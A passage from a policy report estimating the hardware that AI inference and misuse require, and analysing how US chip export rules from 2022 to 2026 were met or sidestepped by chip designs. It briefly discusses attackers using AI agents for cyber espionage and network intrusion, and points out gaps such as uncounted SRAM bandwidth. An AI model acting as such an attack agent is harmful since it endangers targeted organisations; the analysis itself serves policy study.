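If a 50-million-token attempt had the same mix of tokens as the coding-agent logs of Zhu and colleagues, the cache would supply most of them, leaving 2.1 million to prefill and 170,000 to write. An H20 running Llama 3 70B would need about half an hour for the prefill and an hour for the writing. AISI's agents probably write a larger share because they reason at length, and a model good enough for these tasks would need several chips. Even so, one attempt would probably occupy a single server for hours, which is a tiny amount of hardware compared with what training uses.

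AISI's runs also cost little, averaging about $10 and never exceeding $60 with the 50 million limit. This matters for Ord's claim that inference scaling will reduce the number of tasks a given stock of chips can serve. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs: models take on larger tasks, and they use more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. AISI found that the tokens needed rise with human working time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. It calls the relationship proportional, though in these examples tokens rise faster than working time. To the extent that agents use more tokens because their tasks are larger, each chip serves fewer tasks but does no less work overall.

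The steady gain per doubling also limits what a hardware control can achieve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, halving an attacker's token budget would lower the success rate by about five percentage points. The attacker could recover the loss by running the agent twice as long, unless the attack has a deadline.

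Which chip would be best for an attacker depends on how they spend their tokens. Memory bandwidth matters most for one long attempt, while peak FLOP/s matters most for many separate attempts run in the same batch. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens helped most on exam-style questions and least on tasks where the agent changes a computer system as it works.

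Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker who has copied a program can attack it thousands of times from the same starting point, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Their study also states the attacker's budget in hardware terms, which is rare. Using one H100 for eight hours, they raised an open 32-billion-parameter model's score on puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The methods included repeated attempts, longer attempts and further training on the model's own successes. The result shows how little chip time an attacker needs, but they used only one type of chip, so it does not show whether memory or processing speed mattered more.

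### Fraud and propaganda on cheap hardware

Some harmful campaigns need neither a leading model nor many chips. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the hardware needed to repeat known types of abuse with open models of up to 30 billion weights. The cases were:

- a 2015 fraud in which criminals impersonated employees of the company Ubiquiti and took $46 million;
- DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes;
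- phone scams that use cloned voices;
- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on the Brexit referendum.

Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, then measured how many operations and how much memory traffic a V100 needed to generate each piece. Dividing the totals by the time available gives the processing speed and memory bandwidth the campaign requires. Puri repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and deadlines, then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for overlooked work and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

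One V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, or one M2 Ultra, a chip for Apple's desktop computers, could have covered much of the estimated range for every campaign. US export rules restricted neither chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper estimates for all the campaigns.

Generating the Brexit accounts' 65,000 messages would take little computing power. At 75 tokens each, they come to about 4.9 million tokens. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, writing one message at a time over two weeks, would use roughly 6% of a V100's memory bandwidth and less than 0.1% of its peak processing speed. An export limit on chips would have to cover most modern computers to prevent this.

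Live phone fraud is more demanding because the reply has to arrive within a second or two. To write 30 tokens in one second, the same model needs about 420 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which a V100 can supply. A model with 30 billion weights needs 1,800 GB/s, twice the V100's bandwidth, but under 2% of its processing speed. Bandwidth therefore matters far more than processing speed for a single call.

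Puri's comparison leaves out memory capacity. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 GB at 16 bits per weight, but the largest V100 holds 32 GB. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 15 GB and fits. Whether these campaigns can run on a single old chip depends first on memory capacity and how far the attacker can compress the model.

It's less clear that small models are capable enough to cause this harm. Puri cites experiments in which a language model with 7 billion weights was as persuasive as many larger ones, and others in which people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time. But Puri accepts that nobody has fully shown that models this size could carry out the campaigns. The Ubiquiti estimate also assumes that the criminals already control company email accounts. Computing power is cheap enough in these cases that the criminals are probably limited more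 by something else, such as access to accounts or a way to collect the money.

Lowering the limits to catch such campaigns would also restrict ordinary users. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins, for example, took between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations by Puri's estimate, more than the roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ in the Brexit calculation above. Puri's broader claim that every legitimate workload in the study needed more computation than any of the campaigns can't be right, since the study puts a day of call-centre transcription at no more than 10¹⁴ operations.

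Puri agrees that scale directly increases the severity of other harms, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. Limits on computing power should help more against these than against harms like pathogen design, where one capable model might do catastrophic harm with little hardware.

### Attacks by agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted what it called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. The attackers used Anthropic's model through its commercial service, so they needed no AI chips of their own. Export limits on chips would have made no difference, whichever specification the limits used. However, Anthropic could see the traffic and close the accounts.

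Attackers can avoid that kind of oversight by running an open model on their own hardware, which then becomes a constraint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security that discusses the open model Kimi K3, concludes that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network no longer requires one of a few closed models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* also mentions a recent swarm of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries.

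None of these accounts gives the number of agents running at once, the number of tokens they used or the chips that served them. No published study appears to have correlated the hardware available to attackers with the harm they caused, for cyberattacks or any other harm discussed here. Such a study would be difficult because attackers hide their equipment, rent it or use somebody else's service, and the damage also depends on the victim's defences.

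Simulated attacks are the closest substitute, but they usually lack an active opponent. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, call for tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, which could change the results considerably. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could exploit real web vulnerabilities and move through simulated company networks, but their performance varied greatly between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise considers attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Using more tokens might help an agent finish a long attack, but it also gives defenders more activity to notice.

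### Matching measures to harms

Without data on realised harm, the best available method is to identify which part of deployment capacity each harm depends on, then use the formulas for inference to find the matching hardware specification. The table shows the results.

| Harm | What the attacker needs | Best hardware measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with one weapon or one hard exploit | A capable model that fits, with time to run | Memory capacity |
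| Breaking into a network while defenders respond | One fast agent | Memory bandwidth, then interconnect latency |
| Searching large amounts of software for flaws | High total output | Peak FLOP/s times the number of chips, if large batches fit in memory |
| Live phone fraud against many people | Many simultaneous calls at the speed of speech | Memory capacity for the number of calls, bandwidth for the speed |
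| Written propaganda or phishing | Modest total output from a small model | None that spares ordinary computers |
| Mass surveillance of messages | Reading huge amounts of new text | Peak FLOP/s times the number of chips |

Speed matters in a contested break-in because the time available can be short. Wei and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes, and at the fastest 51 seconds, to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. An agent that has to write 170,000 tokens needs about an hour at 46 tokens per second but under six minutes at 500.

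For criminals who don't care which victims they hit, the cost per success is a better guide to risk than the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that this cost becomes an important barrier when attackers with limited resources try many systems and can accept failing on most of them. Hardware affects this cost through the price of a token. A control that doubles the token price halves the attempts a fixed budget can buy, so it would have more effect on these criminals than on a state attacking one important target.

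Measures of data-centre chips are poor indicators of the risk from drones that carry their own processors. A drone's chip has to be small and use little power, and it might run a model that recognises targets but can't generate text. Limits on large AI chips could affect how that model is trained or how an attack is planned, but they would not directly limit the number of drones in the air.

Memory capacity is the best measure for harms that need only one capable model, but the amount required changes over time. Puri analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Benchmark scores can exaggerate this decline, since some developers tune their models to the tests. But if the memory needed for dangerous skills fell even half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about threefold a year, skills that require 500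 GB today would require about 160 GB after one year and 50 GB after two, which some desktop computers already have.

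## What US chip export rules have revealed

Export rules show what a manufacturer builds when a government limits one chip characteristic and leaves the others free, which benchmarks of existing chips cannot show. The United States has changed its limits on AI chips several times since 2022, and NVIDIA redesigned its chips for China after most of the changes. Each episode is only a rough natural experiment, because it involves one main manufacturer and many other things changed at the same time.

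The table compares the chips by NVIDIA's own figures. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions for China.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB |
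| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 141 GB |

### October 2022: speed and links together

Under the first rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800. Its total transfer rate, counted in both directions over all inputs and outputs, had to be at least 600 GB/s. The A100 just met both. Officials applied a presumption of denial to most applications to sell such chips to China.

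The transfer test excluded traffic to "volatile memories", which lose their contents without power. These include HBM, so memory bandwidth did not count. The test also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that the buyer could remove did not exempt a chip.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached the rule's thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of links between chips. NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 by reducing the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and leaving almost everything else unchanged. The H800 needed no licence, even though its processing speed was more than three times the threshold.

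The H800's slower links hardly matter when a single agent is generating tokens. If eight chips share Llama 3 405B and serve one user, they synchronise 378 times per token by Davies and colleagues' counting method, but each chip sends only about 57 kilobytes each time. The slower links add roughly 0.06 milliseconds to the 15 milliseconds a token already takes. They delay prefill more, since the chips exchange results for every input token at once. With a 10,000-token input, they would add about 0.6 seconds to half a second of arithmetic, unless the software overlapped communication with computation.

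DeepSeek's experience suggests that engineers can work with the H800's reduced interconnect bandwidth. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. It also reported that it served all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s on one day in February 2025, when they processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each user got 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies that around 90,000 responses were in progress at any moment. The limit on interconnect bandwidth was the easiest to design around of all those the United States has tried, and it restricted inference the least.

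### October 2023: speed and density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips the rule did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the transfer-rate test from the entry for advanced chips, so slower links no longer exempted a chip, although it told one commenter that it had kept the test.

The Bureau also refined its measure of speed. The 2022 wording used the bit length of an operation's longest input or output, so an 8-bit multiplication that added its result to a 32-bit total could have counted as a 32-bit operation, with four times the score. TPP uses only the bit length of the multiplication's inputs.

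The new element was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. The area includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older, planar ones. The thresholds for data-centre chips were as follows.

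| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice, with a 25-day review |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, with a 25-day review |

NVIDIA responded with three chips, each tucked just under a different threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Threshold it narrowly avoided | Memory bandwidth |
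|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 4.0 TB/s |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 | 0.86 TB/s |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 0.3 TB/s |

The rule treated all three chips as harmless. Their TPPs differ by a factor of 1.5, but their memory bandwidths differ by a factor of 13. By the decode formula, their speeds when running a single agent would also differ by a factor of 13, provided the model fits in their memory.

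The H20 is the most revealing of the three. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with many of the processors switched off, which lowers its performance density because the formula counts the whole area. NVIDIA then gave it more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100 and restored the links to 900 GB/s, none of which the rules still counted.

The rule worked as a limit on processing speed. For the H20, NVIDIA gave up 85% of the H100's TPP and still had to use a full-sized piece of advanced silicon in each chip. That is a much bigger sacrifice than the A800 required, and nobody seems to have found a cheap way around it. But TPP covered too little. Calculations and benchmarks both indicate that the H20 is still good for running a few agents, though poor for reading or bulk output.

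In the same rule, the Bureau asked for ways to exempt chips that buyers could not combine into a large training cluster, which shows how far training dominated its thinking. In its example, a product might contain up to 256 AI chips with fast links among themselves but no more than 1 GB/s to the outside in at least one direction. Training a leading model across many such groups would be very hard. The limit would barely affect inference, because agents exchange text with the outside world and text needs little bandwidth. Davies and colleagues calculated a maximum of 822,000 tokens per second for 128 chips running Llama 3 70B. Doubling that for 256 chips, at about four bytes per token, gives under 7 MB/s, or less than 1% of the limit.

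### December 2024: memory sold separately

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product because it supplies the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The dangers listed in the rule include offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction. These dangers come mostly from people using a finished model.

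The threshold is a memory bandwidth density of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, calculated by dividing a stack's bandwidth by its area. A stack of HBM3, the type on the H100, has a density of about 7, so the limit covers even fairly old HBM. Graphics memory, which sits in separate packages beside the processor, is below 1. As with performance density, dividing by area prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the limit by splitting one fast product into several slow ones.

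Capacity does not appear in the formula at all. A dense but slow memory would pass, however many agents' caches it could hold.

The control applied to HBM sold separately, so it mattered most to Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and need HBM stacks to package with them. HBM already attached to a finished processor followed the rules for that processor. The H20 therefore remained exempt, and each one shipped to China contained 96 GB of HBM. Removing the stacks for reuse was impractical, but buyers could run inference on the H20 as sold.

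### April 2025: the H20 itself

On 9 April 2025 the US government privately notified NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA disclosed the notice to investors and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

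For the first time, a US limit on finished AI chips depended on memory bandwidth. NVIDIA again designed its next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, to stay under the limit. Press reports put the limit at 1.4 TB/s and the chip's bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s. The chip used graphics memory instead of HBM.

If those reports are right, the bandwidth limit restricted memory much as the 2023 rule had restricted processing speed. With 1.4 TB/s, a chip running Llama 3 70B for one user can write at most 20 tokens per second, compared with 57 on the H20. Manufacturers can't avoid this limit with a small design change, because a chip has to read the model's weights to produce tokens. Operators can use smaller models, compress the weights or spread them over more chips, although spreading them requires good links between the chips.

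### The argument over selling such chips

Somala's *Ban the H20* argued that the H20 was a gap in the controls. The rules were based on what training needs, while reasoning models were making inference more valuable. NVIDIA had built a chip that fell under the training limits and outperformed the H100 at small-batch inference. On this view, a buyer barred from the H100 could still get large numbers of chips that were excellent for running models.

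Given the H20's strengths and weaknesses, the phrase "gap in controls on inference" is accurate if the concern is fast agents or models with long contexts, but it overstates the problem if the concern is the total output of a country's data centres.

NVIDIA's main argument against the controls is that they push Chinese customers towards Huawei and other local suppliers. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, made this argument in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended H20 sales on similar grounds that July, saying that the chip was only America's fourth best and would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology. A commenter had raised the same concern after the 2022 rule, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security that it had given Chinese suppliers a significant boost. The Bureau accepted that those suppliers might try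 to fill the gap.

The effect of banning H20 sales to China depends largely on whether Chinese companies could make enough good chips to replace the H20. If they could, a ban would cost NVIDIA sales and deny China little. The HBM control makes this harder for them, because the H20's main strength is its memory and a chip without fast memory is a weak substitute. Selling H20s to China while restricting HBM therefore eased a shortage that the HBM control was meant to create.

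Selling chips can keep customers dependent only if their government lets them buy. In the summer of 2025, Washington agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying it. NVIDIA's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement was introduced to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

### January 2026: speed and memory bandwidth

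According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the policy a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials now judge license applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes HBM. Chips that exceed either limit still face a presumption of denial.

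The limits fit the two named products. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and 6.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the H200 is well below both figures. The H200 improves on the H20 mostly in processing speed, so the policy change increased Chinese buyers' capacity for training, reading and bulk output far more than their ability to speed up a single agent.

An exporter must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, in-package DRAM capacity and peak power consumption at maximum TPP, although the rule does not limit any of these. The testing laboratory does not have to check power consumption. The exporter must explain any change in the specifications since the chip first went on sale.

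The other conditions concern supply, customers and security:

- US customers must have enough of the product, and exports must not delay their orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for them.
- The total TPP shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers.
- The chips must not go to military or military-intelligence users, or to weapons programmes, and none of these may use them remotely.
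- The buyer must check its customers' identities, and the exporter must list remote users based in China, Russia or six other places, or with a parent company there.
- A company that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security, and the testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do its work there.

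The policy covers only exports from the United States. Sales from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first. The Bureau also tells the receiving facility to manage rented access for inference as well as training, which the 2022 and 2023 chip thresholds could not address.

The volume condition may do more against evasion than either performance limit, because a manufacturer can no longer qualify a new chip just by designing it to fall below the thresholds. NVIDIA built the H20 for China, but under this rule a chip with no American customers would have an export allowance of zero. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, although the certifications do not repeat this requirement.

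The volume limit is measured in TPP, but because it applies to each product separately, measuring it in memory or bandwidth would give the same result. For example, half the total TPP of all H200s is also half their total memory and bandwidth.

### Memory that the definition misses

"Total DRAM bandwidth" means the bandwidth between a chip and DRAM chips inside or outside its package. This includes graphics memory, so bandwidth still counts if a designer replaces HBM with a slower kind of DRAM. But the definition excludes some fast memory.

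Static random-access memory (SRAM) is built into the processor. It is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space, so most AI chips use it only for small caches, though a few designs keep the model's weights in it. SRAM doesn't count toward total DRAM bandwidth or the packaged memory capacity that exporters must report.

The first chip from the start-up Groq has no HBM, only 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s. It performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 6,000, which is fast enough to need a licence for China. Yet it is well within the January limits, even though its memory bandwidth is 12 times the cap, because the cap counts only DRAM bandwidth and the chip has no DRAM.

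Llama 3 70B, at one byte per weight, would need at least 305 such chips, not counting memory for caches. Each chip can read its entire memory in 2.9 microseconds. Even if the chips did this one after another, reading the whole model would take 0.9 milliseconds per token, compared with 14.6 on an H200. Delays between chips would reduce this advantage, but an operator would still choose this kind of hardware to run a few very fast agents. Under the January rule, such a chip would count as less powerful than an H200 on both measures.

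The hundreds of chips are a real obstacle. A limit on each chip's TPP does not catch them, but together they have more than 100 times the TPP of one H200, so a limit on a buyer's total TPP easily would.

Putting the SRAM on a second piece of silicon in the same package would not change the outcome, because the definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes traffic within a package and the clause that assigns leftover bandwidth to the memory total mentions only DRAM. High-bandwidth flash would escape control in the same way. The 2022 rule would have covered it, because flash keeps its contents without power and traffic to such memory counted towards the 600 GB/s threshold.

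Designers could also get around the memory limit with ordinary DRAM. If a chip reaches some of its memory through its links to other devices, that traffic can count as interconnect bandwidth, which the January rule doesn't limit. A designer could therefore keep the counted memory bandwidth just below 6,500 GB/s and put more memory behind the links. The exporter would have to report the interconnect bandwidth, and officials could refuse the licence, but they would be relying on their judgement rather than a fixed threshold.

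The SRAM question became a practical one in March 2026, when reports appeared that NVIDIA was preparing a Chinese version of its newly unveiled Groq 3 LPU, a chip for fast inference based on Groq's technology. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) cites a source who said the Chinese chips were not downgraded. That would make sense if SRAM bandwidth doesn't count under the export rules. NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026).

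NVIDIA issued another denial after a similar report in August. In Reuters' *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026), the company says it has no sales of these chips in China and plans no China-specific version. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, reported that month that the system built around the chip had reached full production. The chip launched after the January rule, so the condition in the rule's summary would seem to exclude it. Still, the Bureau could close the gap more securely by counting the bandwidth of any memory that holds weights or caches, whatever the memory is made of.

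### Sales under the January rule

H200 sales to China needed approval from both Washington and Beijing. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that China had given full approval after months of talks, and TrendForce reported the same week that H200 production was restarting. The number of chips delivered since then is unclear and can't be inferred from the approvals.

By November, both the chips China rented abroad and the NVIDIA cards it could get under the export rules were running short, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). NVIDIA's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and the black-market price of a B300 rack had climbed to $2.8 million. Later that month, the new rule on remote access restricted rentals further.

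Forecasters should be careful not to assume that China will gain all the computing capacity that export rules permit. The January rule would allow a great many H200s into China, but the number that arrives depends on Beijing's decisions, American demand for the same chip, and whether manufacturers would rather use their factories for newer chips.

### The limit nobody has tried

No US rule has capped a finished chip's memory capacity, so there is no evidence of how manufacturers would respond to a cap. Under the January rule, they could raise capacity freely. For example, a chip with 1,000 GB of memory and 6.4 TB/s of bandwidth would pass both tests, yet it could hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits and still have 500 GB left for agents' caches. With its memory full, each agent would get about six tokens per second. That is slow for a break-in against alert defenders but adequate for many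 agents working in the background.

A limit on memory capacity would probably be easier to work around than one on speed or bandwidth, because buyers can compress weights and caches and move idle caches to ordinary drives. It could still be useful alongside those other limits. The rules so far suggest that how measures are combined matters as much as which ones are used. The 2022 rule exempted a chip that fell below either of two thresholds. The 2023 rule required a chip to stay below several thresholds at once, and NVIDIA gave up processing speed to comply. The January rule requires low values on two measures together, which leaves designers free to improve capacity and links.

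### Smuggling, stockpiles and better software

China's AI capacity is a poor test of any of these limits, because much of it may come from chips that the limits were meant to keep out. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips.

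Part of their evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of this gap is normal because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in trade statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain data, and their larger estimate also relies on private sources.

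Smuggling makes it hard to tell which chips were used for a Chinese model or service. If a lab has H20s, smuggled B300s and a rented cluster in Malaysia, its success is weak evidence of what an H20 can do. DeepSeek's figures for the H800 are more useful because DeepSeek names the chip. The black-market price suggests that the rules make the best chips scarce and expensive in China but don't keep them out.

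Export rules affect deployment with a delay, because chips sold legally before a rule stay in use. DeepSeek served its users on H800s in February 2025, 16 months after the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule that stopped their sale. The Bureau defended starting its 2022 controls suddenly by arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Even so, exporters of high-bandwidth memory had until 31 December 2024 to comply with a rule that took effect on 2 December. A forecast based only on what China may buy today would miss several years of earlier purchases.

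Software improvements also weaken export limits over time. A limit caps a chip's specifications when it is sold, but a few years of work like that on latent attention can recover much of the lost performance. Comparisons of Chinese inference before and after a rule therefore tend to understate the effect of the hardware restriction.

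## Models that convert chips into numbers of agents

Limits on individual chips do not restrict how many chips somebody may use at once. In November 2026 the United States began to restrict that number too. Any limit on the number of chips implies an estimate of what that many chips can do, and forecasters need the same estimate to predict how many agents a company or country could run.

### A limit of 12 million TPP

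For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security that export rules did not cover cloud computing. The Bureau's rule of 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exemption. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

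Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and officials decide each application case by case.

The rule's summary mentions only the training of advanced models. Its background section states a wider aim of restricting computing power that companies could use for "training or running" them, and lists coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, although these do a lot of inference.

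The table converts the limit into chips. A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Total memory bandwidth | Total memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3.6 PB/s | 107 TB |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.7 PB/s | 64 TB |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1.8 PB/s | 64 TB |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.6 PB/s | 58 TB |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 1.6 PB/s | 24 TB |

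The B300 and GB300 rows describe nearly the same chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the B300's 4-bit speed at 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, while NVIDIA rates the version in its GB300 racks at 15 quadrillion.

The total bandwidth allowed is 12,000,000 times a chip's memory bandwidth divided by its TPP, so it falls whenever a new chip's TPP grows by a larger factor than its bandwidth. From the H200 to the GB300, TPP rose 3.8-fold and bandwidth only 1.7-fold, so the same limit allows less than half as much bandwidth. Rubin raised both by a similar factor, so the bandwidth allowed stopped falling. But its memory capacity stayed at 288 GB per chip, so the total capacity allowed fell by more than half.

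Some of the decline is because TPP is calculated using whichever number format gives the highest score, and the GB300's advantage over the B200 is almost entirely in 4-bit arithmetic. A customer who runs models at 8 bits gains little from faster 4-bit arithmetic but may use 40% fewer chips.

The limit would allow 2,000 of Groq's first SRAM-only chips, which together would have 160 PB/s of bandwidth, 44 times as much as the H200s, but only 460 GB of memory.

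### How many agents that allows

DeepSeek-V3 is convenient for estimates because its design is public. Suppose every group of eight chips holds one copy of its 671 billion weights at one byte each, and every agent has a context of 100,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a similar median, 88,000 tokens, for replayed coding sessions. At two bytes per number, each agent's cache takes about 7 GB.

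An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold the weights and 65 caches. The limit allows 94 such servers, so about 6,100 agents fit. The other columns use the decode formula, assuming each token goes to a random set of experts.

| Chips at the limit | Agents that fit | Speed of each with memory full | Agents at 50 tokens/s | Agents at 200 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H200s | 6,100 | 37 tokens/s | 3,700 | 560 |
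| 333 B200s | 5,000 | 42 tokens/s | 3,700 | 490 |
| 200 GB300s | 5,800 | 28 tokens/s | 2,300 | 300 |
| 85 Rubins | 2,300 | 67 tokens/s | 2,300 | 390 |

These are upper limits for agents all writing at the same moment. Storing the caches at 8 bits would double the number that fit. A context of 272,000 tokens, which one in ten of the replayed inputs exceeded, would cut the number by nearly two-thirds. Actual software also uses well under the full bandwidth. A reasonable range for the 200 GB300s is therefore about 1,000 to 10,000 agents at work, depending mostly on context length and speed.

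The number of live sessions can be far larger than the number of busy agents. The developers' coding agents described earlier ran the model for only 3.3% of a session's life. If the operator moved idle caches to ordinary memory or drives, chips that can serve 5,800 busy agents could serve roughly 175,000 sessions of that kind. The number of agents can therefore differ by a factor of 30 on the same hardware, depending on whether it counts busy agents or live sessions.

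DeepSeek's own service provides a check on these calculations. About 1,800 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 28 million, served all its users on one day in February 2025. At the same ratio, 12 million TPP would have handled 38,000 responses at once and produced 70 billion output tokens a day. This is many more simultaneous responses than in the table because most of DeepSeek's were chatbot replies with short contexts.

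Benchmark results are harder to reconcile with the table. In Artificial Analysis' test with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 supported 1.4. At those rates, 200 GB300s would run 11,500 agents and 757 H200s would run about 1,060. Together, the H200s have more than twice the bandwidth and nearly twice the memory of the GB300s, but would run less than a tenth as many agents.

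One reason is the size of the model. V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 800 GB at 4 bits, which is 71% of the memory of an eight-chip H200 server but only 4% of a GB300 rack's. The rack's fast links matter too. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) lists 61,354 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack and 21,053 for B300s in a single server, although the chips are almost the same. Uneven tuning, discussed earlier, is probably another reason.

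The benchmark counts against simply replacing TPP with bandwidth. The GB300 ran 11 times as many agents as the H200 per unit of TPP, 20 times as many per unit of memory capacity, and about 25 times as many per unit of bandwidth. TPP was the least inaccurate of the three in this comparison, but it was still off by a large factor of 11.

Memory capacity tracks throughput better in a comparison of more similar systems. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 rack delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on the same model. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the GB300's 50% larger memory, which allowed an arrangement of prefill and decode that would not fit on the GB200 rack.

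### Training and running under the same limit

The limit restricts training much more than it restricts deployment. At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 1.5 quintillion operations per second. A cluster that sustained 40% of that for 90 days would complete about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold for the EU's extra duties. The same cluster could serve two-fifths of the users DeepSeek had in early 2025.

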